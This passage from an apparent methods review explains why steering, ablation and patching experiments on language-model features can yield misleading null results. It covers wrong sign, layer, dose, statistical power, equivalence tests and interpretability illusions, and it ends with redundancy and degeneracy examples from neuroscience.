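Choosing features by output score made steering work better. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is slightly circular, because the output score also measures whether steering promotes words on the list. AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model grades the steered text, is more independent. There, the filter raised the scores for autoencoder features at two layers of Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 and from 0.39 to 0.47, gains of about 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered results with the 0.19 and 0.14 originally reported for AxBench, not with their own unfiltered run.

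Even a lenient threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. A researcher who picks a feature by its label, steers with it and sees no effect has therefore learned very little, because most features would give the same result on this kind of test.

### Wrong sign

Researchers usually match a direction to a feature using the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which stays the same if the direction is reversed. The sign therefore doesn't affect the match, but it matters for steering. Bal (2026) encountered this problem in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* while auditing sparse autoencoders on small artificial networks whose true features were known. In one test case, the autoencoder's direction pointed away from the feature, and Bal's code steered along it in the positive direction. This pushed the network's output below zero, and a ReLU function then set it to zero,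 so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. With the sign corrected, the effect was positive.

Fixing the error revealed zero effects with a different cause. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite ends of a single axis. The autoencoder learned one direction for each axis, but its encoder could activate only for the positive end. One such direction was active on every input that contained feature 1 and on none of 500 that contained feature 8, although it was almost exactly opposite to feature 8 (a cosine of −0.9997). Ablating it on inputs that contained feature 8 had no effect because it was already inactive. But pushing it in the negative direction changed feature 8's output 310 times as much as the other features' outputs on average.

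Bal therefore reports each ablation effect together with how often the direction was active. This distinguishes an active direction whose removal made no difference from one that was already off. In a repeat of the audit on a toy network with 32 features, 2 of 22 well-matched features in a good autoencoder and 3 of 18 in a poor one were never active when they should have been. When Bal tried 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only 7 had a reasonable match. One of those was never active, but 7 matches are too few to estimate a rate.

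In language models, the right sign may also depend on the input. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work that found some concepts "anti-steerable", meaning the steering vector has the opposite of the intended effect. If a vector raises a behavior on half the inputs and lowers it on the other half, the average effect can be zero even though the vector changed the behavior on every input. Measuring the effect on each input separately would reveal this.

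### Wrong layer or position

Steering at too late a layer leaves few layers to act on the change, while steering at too early a layer subjects the change to all of the model's later processing. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoder features from across its 32 layers. They found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in the early layers and had little influence in the late layers. They based this on examples rather than a systematic count.

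In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest dose of each feature, up to 20, that raised a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through the model, only 2 of 75 features failed to reach this threshold, but at layer 36, 46 of 100 failed. When Khan and colleagues looked at the raw text, they saw refusals drop substantially at a dose of −20, so the features that failed did affect refusal. Their results are right-censored, meaning that the required dose is above 20 by an unknown amount.

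One likely reason is that the residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, so the same dose is a smaller fraction of the activation at layer 36 than at layer 20. This fits with Arad and colleagues' finding that late layers contain the most output features. A late feature can promote a particular word directly, but refusing a request involves a whole response, and earlier layers have probably done much of the computation for that by then.

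Many studies test every concept at one layer and one dose. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that this makes many steerable concepts look unsteerable, because the best combination of layer and dose differs between concepts. Some concepts respond over a wide range of layers and doses, and others only over a narrow one. The researchers suggest first trying layers where the activation differences between texts with and without the concept point in similar directions, which cut the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by about 40%. But even the best setting they found tended to work less well for concepts whose direction changed a lot from one question to another. According to Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, steering at a bad layer can be worse than not steering at all.

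The token position also matters. In one example, Shafran and Geva tried to make the model complete "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" with "green". Capacity was highest at the final token, where many researchers would steer, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at "green", seven tokens before the end, had a predicted effect 3.2 times as large as steering at the final token.

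They also tested token position on longer texts by steering at only a quarter of the tokens. Choosing the tokens with the highest predicted effect improved steering scores by 44% on average over choosing at random, while choosing those with the lowest reduced them by 15.5%. Walsh and Barkett steered only at the final token, so their null result on risky choices could also be due to token position.

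### Wrong dose and saturated behavior

Steering can fail to test a feature if the dose is too small to have a measurable effect or so large that it ruins the text. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a feature labeled as referring to coffee's effects on health, using the prompt "My favorite drink is". At a dose of 5, the answer changed from a margarita to coffee. At 6 it became "a simple cup of hot tea", with coffee mentioned only later, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Other features needed a dose of 10 or more to have any effect. A study that tested every feature at 8 would have missed the effects of those features as well as the coffee feature, which had already stopped working properly.

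Sometimes steering changes the text, but not in the way the feature's label suggests. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a dose of 1, and to tennis at a dose of 2. A feature labeled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at doses of 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon. Counting mentions of tennis at a dose of 1, or of pigeons at any of the three doses, would have given a null result. But Ronge and colleagues show one randomly sampled answer at each dose, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be partly due to chance.

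*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a roughly single-peaked response to dose, with weak steering doing little and strong steering interfering with normal answers. Testing only one low and one high dose could therefore miss the peak. A better way to search is to express the dose as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer, as in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which tried eight fractions between 0.05 and 0.5 at 28 layers. High doses in the middle layers gave the most control but made the text less coherent, so it makes sense to record coherence at each dose too.

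How researchers handle broken text can affect the result. Khan and colleagues left out answers that were very short, repetitive or incoherent, which removed about 24% of answers at one layer. At layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, so much of the text was broken that they excluded the layer from their main analysis. They also used a keyword search that caught only 57.5% of refusals, so some features may have reached the threshold at lower doses than the study recorded.

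The dose that a feature needs also depends partly on its neighbors. Khan and colleagues found that features whose directions lie close to many others in the autoencoder generally needed smaller doses. Their explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, which may promote the same behavior. An isolated feature lacks this added effect, so a null result at a given dose is weaker evidence against it. When a feature with many close neighbors does have an effect, those neighbors may have contributed.

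Strong steering raises another problem, because almost any large enough change to the activations will change the output in some way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes steering vectors that had to be much larger than the model's natural activation changes to work well. The study compared the intended direction with four others of the same length. In Llama, the intended direction had a normalized effect of 0.82, while the others ranged from −0.32 to 0.09, so size alone did not explain the effect. The difference was less clear in a second model. A researcher who increases the steering strength until the output changes needs such a comparison to show that the feature caused the change.

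Steering at a suitable strength can still produce a null result if the behavior is already near its limit. If a model refuses 98% of the prompts in a test, adding a refusal feature can raise that rate by at most 2 percentage points. Subtracting the feature leaves far more room for change, as does using prompts that the model refuses about half the time. Measuring the logit difference also helps, because it can keep increasing when the refusal rate has almost no room to rise.

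### When "not significant" means "no effect"

Even a well-targeted steering experiment can miss a real effect if it has too little data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that a p-value of 0.30 does not show the absence of an effect, since the study may have been too small to detect one.

Suppose a model refuses 50% of 200 borderline requests without steering and 53% of another 200 with it. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 5, or from −6.8 to +12.8. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a rise of 12 points, which most researchers would consider important.

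The problem here is low power. Power is the probability of getting a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. With a standard error of 5 points, a true effect of 5 points would be significant only about 17% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the rule that the smallest effect a study has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times the standard error, which is 14 points here.

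To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to decide how large it would need to be to matter. They should choose this threshold, called the smallest effect size of interest, before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction, which they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

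With limits of ±5 points, the steering experiment could come out in several ways:

| Requests per condition | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3 | −6.8 to 12.8 | −5.2 to 11.2 | Inconclusive |
| 5,000 | +1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | Too small to matter |
| 50,000 | +1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Significant, but too small to matter |

These figures apply when each condition uses different requests. Running the same requests with and without steering usually gives narrower intervals for the same amount of computing.

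Experiments that count changed answers are often very small. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, steering corrected none of the 18 wrong answers. If those 18 were a random sample, the true correction rate could still be as high as 15% (with 95% confidence).

Choosing the limits takes judgment. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to test whether eight models it had grouped together were equivalent, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. It also checked limits of 3 and 7. For steering, the limits could reasonably be set by how much the behavior differs between texts that naturally have the feature and texts that lack it.

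Researchers who have no good basis for choosing a limit on effect size can report the tightest one their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even a trivial effect to be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that such a limit rules out only effects larger than the limit itself. If the limit is wider than any sensible threshold, the result is inconclusive rather than null.

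An equivalence test also covers only the push the researchers made, at the layer, position and dose they chose. Bal's push, which had the wrong sign, would have given exactly 0.0 on any number of similar inputs and passed the test with any limits.

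## Information a model carries but does not use

Sometimes steering has no effect because the model does not use the feature. To show this, researchers need an exact definition of irrelevance. Let y(x, s) be a measure of the behavior on input x when an experimenter sets the feature to the value s. The feature's largest effect is

R = max |y(x, s) − y(x, s′)|

where the maximum covers every context x in a chosen set C and every pair of values, s and s′, that the feature takes naturally. The feature is causally irrelevant to the behavior, in those contexts and at size ε, if R is smaller than ε.

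This definition combines two existing ones. Global irrelevance, as Raskutti and colleagues define it, requires R to be exactly zero, but they also describe gene studies that ignore any effect below a threshold ε. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a layer's "behavioral null-space" as the changes to its activations that don't change the output for any input in a chosen set. Adding inputs to the set can shrink this space but never enlarge it.

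Changing any part of the definition can change whether a direction counts as relevant. A direction that tracks whether a loss is settled may be relevant to how a model describes the loss but not to how much it bets. C has to specify whether other components are intact, because a perfect backup is irrelevant until someone removes the component it backs up. The definition is limited to natural values because a large enough push along almost any direction changes the output.

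No one can test every context, but if none of 648 randomly chosen prompts shows an effect as large as ε, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.5% of all prompts of that kind would.

### Varying, decodable and used

A behavior can vary with a concept, a probe can decode the concept, and the model can use it. These are separate properties, and they come apart in several ways:

| Behavior varies with the concept | Decodable | Used | How this can happen |
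|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The model reacts to something that tends to accompany the concept |
| No | Yes | No | The representation is a by-product |
| No | Yes | Yes | The concept's effect depends on another feature and averages out |
| Yes | No | Yes | The probe is too simple or reads the wrong layer |

Raskutti and colleagues give an example of an effect that averages out. In their example, a behavior occurs when exactly one of two features is on, and each feature is independently on half the time. Knowing the value of one feature then doesn't help predict the behavior, although switching that feature always changes whether the behavior occurs.

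### Bets on open and settled losses

Walsh and Barkett tested all three properties using a finding from behavioral economics. In 2016 Alex Imas showed that people take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, and less after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett collected 54,450 answers from 25 models. Each answer included a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The answers varied with the framing, but larger settled losses tended to raise the bets, the opposite of what people do.

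They then took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and computed a direction in Gemma 3 4B by subtracting the average layer-18 activation for the open versions from the average for the settled ones. On 756 new pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. On the 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment, it scored higher 81% of the time, so the information was still decodable on those prompts.

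Prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along the direction drew bets 84 francs larger. But after Walsh and Barkett controlled for things like the subject of the prompt and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within pairs, a bigger gap along the direction hardly predicted a bigger gap in bets (correlation of 0.07).

Finally, they steered along the direction on the 648 prompts in those 324 pairs. Between 473 and 483 prompts gave usable answers at each dose:

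| Dose | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median change in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.2 | +0.013 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.2 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.2 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.8 | −0.080 | 0 |

Walsh and Barkett conclude that Gemma has a direction representing whether a loss is settled, but that this direction does not control its choices, most plausibly because it is not connected to whatever picks the numbers. They argue that the steering was not too weak, because even weak steering should have had opposite effects at positive and negative doses.

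This argument is not convincing, because a weak push can easily have effects too small to separate from noise, whatever their sign. The risk preferences also did move in opposite directions. They rose at −50 and then fell steadily as the dose increased, so pushing toward "settled" went with slightly less risk, as it does in people after a loss. The whole range is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and without confidence intervals it could be chance, but this pattern doesn't clearly show that the direction does nothing. The zero medians are also weak evidence of no effect, because a median stays at zero even if 49% of the answers move the same way.

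It is also unclear how large the doses were. The settled and open versions of the betting prompts differed by an average of 137 units along the direction, and the training pairs by 417. If these figures were calculated with a vector of length 1, like the one used for steering, the largest dose was about the size of the difference between the betting prompts, and the negative dose was barely a third of it. If they were calculated with the raw difference between the averages, that vector has a length of √417, or about 20. The betting prompts would then differ by only about 7 units, and even the smallest dose would be seven times as large. The doses could therefore be either modest or extreme, which changes what a null result means.

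The positive control, in which Gemma labeled the scenarios "realized" or "paper", doesn't settle whether the bets depend on the feature. Gemma strongly preferred "paper", getting 86% of the open cases right but only 17% of the settled ones. The control also used a slightly different direction, computed from all the pairs, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. Steering moved these labels, the most direct expression of the feature, by only 6 percentage points, so its effect on bets could be very small even if they did depend on the feature. Weak steering therefore explains the null result at least as well as irrelevance does. The experiment does show that this steering, at one layer and one token position, did not change the typical bet.

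Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction in each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese text. Steering along it at layer 18 made the answers to English prompts almost entirely Chinese (99% of characters, against 3% when steering equally strongly in a random direction). Outside the last layer, steering worked well at two to three times the natural difference between the languages. If Walsh and Barkett used only modest steering strengths, they never reached that range.

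Srivastav also found a null result that would have been misleading on its own. Projecting the direction out of an early or middle layer left the answers to Chinese prompts at their usual 89% Chinese. Doing the same at the last layer cut that to 18%. Later layers can presumably recover the language from other sources, such as the Chinese words in the prompt, but no layers remain to do this after the last one.

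### Removing what a probe reads

Tests that remove decodable information go back to amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The method uses a probe to locate a property, removes the directions the probe finds, and measures how much the model's performance changes (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*). Elazar's team found that a property could be easy to decode without being important for the task.

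Later critics pointed out that the removal must be selective as well as complete. If it damages other information, performance may drop even if the model never used the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the idea to a single probe to find out which parts of its direction the model relied on. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". At layer 20, an existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did affect them.

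To find out, they broke the activations down into the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would change the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance alone would have produced fewer than one.

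They then ablated sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing 54 features that were high in both rankings raised the flip rate to 27%, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from broken text. The size of the change does not explain them either, since removing the most probe-aligned features took away more than twice as much of the activation as removing the features high in both rankings. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the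 gap narrowed, with flip rates of 12.2% for the features high in both rankings, 8.5% for the probe-only ones and 1.0% for random ones.

The probe therefore gave a lot of weight to features that had relatively little effect on the answer. Removing them still flipped about six times as many answers as removing random features, but that is a weak baseline, because most autoencoder features are off at any given token and removing 16 random ones probably changes almost nothing. Choosing features by high gradient worked no better than choosing them by alignment with the probe. The most effective set came from a method that also accounted for how active each feature was, so probes can help to find the features a model uses.

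In one test of 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal took away a push toward "True" but did not make the model honest. Testing only the full set of 126 features that were high in both rankings would have missed most of the effect. As the researchers removed more of these features, the flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 removed and then fell to 10% with all 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way.

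### Directions that work by an unused route

Researchers can sometimes change a behavior by pushing or patching a direction that the model does not normally use for it. Successful steering is therefore not enough to show that the model normally uses the direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that copies its input. Given the number x, it computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected, meaning that no change to it affects the output. The value h₂ is dormant: it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when researchers patch from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1:

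| Direction patched | Hidden values afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, but patching the diagonal between them works as well as patching h₃. The diagonal patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and passes it on through h₂, a route the network never uses on its own.

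Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence as Chen and colleagues, such as one about John giving a drink to Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output, here making the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching a direction inside one MLP layer reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. But most of the dimensions inside that layer have no effect on what it writes to the residual stream, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching everything inside the layer slightly increased the lead. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, reducing the lead by 141% before they removed a comparable part and by 128% afterward.

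Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the test also rejects h₃, which everyone agrees is the genuine direction in the small network. Only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) of h₃'s direction can affect the output, and patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Their calculation leaves that part at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as is usual in patching, gives the full 5. But the rescaled diagonal also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one hidden direction that affects the output, and h₃ and the diagonal both have a part along it. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, although for a somewhat different reason. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the example are artificial, since rotating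 the hidden layer swaps the roles of h₃ and the diagonal.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The 46.7% reduction in the right name's lead over the wrong one changed only 4.2% of the answers, so they think the experiment failed to find anything. A lead can halve without changing the answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their original paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that halves the lead is important. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other facts.

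The deeper disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider these directions real features of the network's geometry, and they see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid dimensions that later layers ignore. That is a fair defense of the claim that patching the direction can control the output, but it does not show where GPT-2 normally stores the order of the names. The best evidence on that question is that patching the MLP layer's entire output did not have the effect that patching the single direction had. The layer could still contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this would happen in so many layers.

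Untrained directions can have the same problem. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the difference between two class averages moved an example from class B to class A, but only by activating a unit that was inactive on every natural example. Adding the difference could also have a delayed effect. In a later layer that received an extra context signal, the altered example stayed in class A while the signal was below 0.75 and moved to a third class, C, above that. Without the alteration, the signal would have had to exceed 1.25 to produce class C. Tests that used only weak signals would have missed the delayed effect.

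It is harder to say how often this happens in real models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task that required "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through three of the four kinds of pathway. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was much lower in the smaller models but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. On the "he or she" task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to the model's natural activations than genuine patches were, so checking that a patched activation looks normal gives little protection.

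Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They held the later neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the most obvious directions, where about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious. But the test missed nearly all the planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The results suggest that ordinary patches rarely use hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range, at least on these simple tasks, but they provide little evidence about pathways that rely on unusual combinations.

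### When irrelevance is the best reading

The easiest way to test whether a loss being open or settled affects Gemma's bets is to rewrite prompts so that only the status of the loss changes. This requires no access to the activations, and it alters everything in the model that carries that information at once. If the bets stay within, say, 10 francs of each other across many varied pairs of prompts, the status of the loss has no net effect worth explaining, however well a probe can decode it. Walsh and Barkett's main behavioral results pool 25 models, so they do not establish this for Gemma.

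If the bets differ, some other change in the wording might be the cause, so the experimenter has to intervene on the feature. Irrelevance is a good explanation for a null result only if the steering is strong. On a labeling task that Gemma can do, steering should move its answers for open losses most of the way to its answers for settled ones. The betting test should then use the same direction, layer, token positions and steering strengths. Those strengths should stay close to the natural difference between open and settled losses, and later neurons should stay within their normal ranges, because a control that succeeds through a dormant pathway would not be evidence about the feature. Removing the feature, along with anything else that carries the same information, should affect the bets as little as adding it does. The experimenter should also check individual prompts, not just averages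 and medians.

Finding what the bets do depend on would help even more. For example, if patching Gemma's representation of the amount of money reproduced the whole difference in bets between the two versions of a prompt, the status of the loss would have little left to explain.

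## Redundancy and degeneracy in brains and networks

Removing a feature that the model uses can also give a null result if another part of the model can do the same work. Biologists call a system redundant, in the strict sense, if it has several identical parts that do the same job, and degenerate if parts with different structures can do it. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is found at every level of biology. The standard example, which Bernard (2023) also gives in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, is the genetic code, in which several codons stand for the same amino acid.

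Because it is often unclear whether two parts of a neural network have the same structure, redundancy here covers any case where several parts can each support a behavior. Degeneracy is the case where those parts differ in structure and may not be interchangeable in other tasks. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Someone with an injured left hand could still lift the cup, but would probably struggle to tie a shoelace. A null result from removing one part would hold for every task if the parts were exact copies with the same connections, but if they are degenerate, it holds only for tasks like those in the experiment.

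Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to brain-damaged patients in 2002. If two sets of areas can each perform a task, no area that belongs to only one set is necessary, and an area that relies on the rest of its set is not sufficient either. This complicates researchers' hope that lesions would identify the necessary areas and brain imaging the sufficient ones. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes how people can remember a pair of items as a single unit or as two linked items, with the second strategy more likely to use the hippocampus. Whether an experiment finds a role for the hippocampus therefore depends partly on which strategy the participants choose.

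### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy in bits

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties based on mutual information. I(X; O) is the number of bits that knowing X reveals about the output O. Redundancy is the information in the separate parts minus the information in all of them together:

R = I(X₁; O) + … + I(Xₙ; O) − I(X₁, …, Xₙ; O)

Suppose the output is one random bit and two parts each hold a copy of it. Each copy gives 1 bit of information about the output, and the two together also give 1 bit, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the parts hold independent random bits and the output contains both, R = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the output is instead on when exactly one of the two parts is on, neither part alone gives any information about it, but the two together determine it, so R = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the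 Evolution of Animats* uses the same kind of quantity with its sign reversed to measure how much information a network processes beyond what its individual nodes do.

A score of zero does not rule out copies, because R subtracts synergy from redundancy. Suppose two parts hold copies of the same bit, and each also holds a private bit. If the output encodes the copied bit and whether the private bits differ, then R = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

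Measuring information by observation alone would also count copies that the system never uses, so Tononi and colleagues randomized parts of the system and measured how much the output varied with them. But the result can depend on the state of the other parts. In an OR gate, randomizing one input gives 1 bit if the other input is off and 0 bits if it is on, while randomizing both gives 0.81 bits. Redundancy is the sum of the two single-input values minus the value for both, so it is 1.19 bits if the other input is off each time and −0.81 bits if it is on. Steering can detect an input to an OR gate that ablation misses for the same reason.

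Their measure of degeneracy compares groups of parts of every size k with the share of the information that a group that size would have if information grew in proportion to size:

D = Σₖ [average I(k parts; O) − (k/n) × I(all n parts; O)]

Degeneracy is high when small groups of parts already have much of the whole's influence. If we use the observed information again, the two copies score (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1) = 0.5 bits, and the two different bits score (1 − 1) + (2 − 2) = 0 bits. The formula does not depend on how the parts are built, so identical copies also get a positive score.

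This approach can mistake inert parts for degenerate ones. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, generated networks of ten on/off nodes and cut more and more of their connections. Measured degeneracy rose, although it should fall if it reflects the ability to survive damage. They suspected that the cuts had isolated some nodes, whose activity then never changed. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell as they cut more connections.

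Ay and Krakauer avoid some of this confusion by measuring how much a node contributes to the network's function separately from how much that function changes when the node is removed. A null ablation shows only that the change is small.

Degeneracy and redundancy have different meanings in active inference, a theory that treats the brain as a model predicting the causes of its sensations. Sajid and colleagues define degeneracy as the uncertainty (entropy) that remains in beliefs about what caused an observation, and redundancy as how far those beliefs moved from where they started. Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to use either hand. If the observer learns only that the person lifted a cup, degeneracy is 1 bit and redundancy is 0. If the observer then learns that the person used the right hand, degeneracy is 0 and redundancy is 1 bit. These scores change even though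 the person has two working hands throughout, so they cannot be compared with those of Tononi and colleagues.

### Removing two areas at once

A well-known example of a backup in the brain involves eye movements. The superior colliculus and the frontal eye field, a patch of cortex at the front of the brain, can each direct a monkey's eyes to a target. The frontal eye field sends signals to the colliculus but also has a route to the brainstem that bypasses it. In experiments published in 1979 and 1980, Peter Schiller and colleagues removed one or both structures. Monkeys that lost either structure recovered and could look at visual targets almost normally, but those that lost both had severe and lasting difficulty doing so.

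Both structures therefore mattered, although a lesion to either one alone had almost no effect when tested after recovery. Sajid and colleagues attribute such superadditive effects to degeneracy. An effect is superadditive when two lesions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Bell and Bultitude (2018) note in *Methods matter* that animals need a few days to a few weeks to recover from this kind of surgery before testing. The surviving structure may already have been able to do the whole job in the healthy brain, or it may have become able to during the monkeys' recovery. They also warn that removing tissue by suction can cut fibers that only pass through the area, so a double lesion may disconnect more than the two intended targets.

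Schiller and colleagues later found that removing the colliculus abolished "express saccades", very fast eye movements that begin about a tenth of a second after a target appears, while removing the frontal eye field did not. Either structure is enough for looking at a target, but express saccades require the colliculus, so this is a case of degeneracy.

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016), Li, Daie and colleagues used light to silence brain tissue temporarily, which leaves no time for slow recovery. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited through a short delay, and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the delay, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain represented the planned direction.

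When the researchers briefly silenced one side early in the delay, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the correct plan, and the mice usually still chose correctly. When they silenced both sides, the information about direction did not return, and the mice did much worse. Evidently, the intact side had restored the plan on the silenced side. In mice with the main connection between the hemispheres cut, each side could still hold a plan on its own, so neither was just a passive copy of the other.

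This null result also depended on timing. Earlier experiments in the same laboratory had silenced one side until the end of the delay, and the mice's choices did change. The other side could restore the plan only if it had time before the mouse responded.

*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* used light to silence two areas that control a mouse's front legs, separately and together. Silencing both while the mice were responding impaired them more than silencing either one, even when the combined test used weaker light, so the total amount of light does not explain the difference. Silencing either area alone during the delay before the response left the mice able to tell the stimuli apart. The study could not determine whether the two areas were redundant or whether other areas compensated.

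### The same rhythm from different circuits

In the eye-movement and planning experiments, one brain had two ways to do a task. Degeneracy can also exist between individuals, when different arrangements produce the same result. The classic case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Its pyloric circuit has a pacemaker group and two types of follower neurons, which fire in a fixed order. According to *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (Mizusaki and O'Donnell, 2021), the properties of these neurons vary two- to threefold between animals whose circuits work equally well.

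Bernard describes two computer models of the pyloric circuit, from work by Eve Marder's group, that produce almost the same rhythm with very different ion channels and connections. He imagines blocking a particular potassium current, which might weaken the rhythm in one network but have no effect in the other because that network barely uses the current. If the blocker weakened the rhythm by 40% in half the animals and had no effect in the rest, the average reduction would be 20%, which no animal showed.

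Heat can expose these hidden differences. Bernard explains that only some animals keep a stable rhythm as the temperature rises, depending on how their circuits are built. The circuits would look equivalent if they were tested only at a comfortable temperature.

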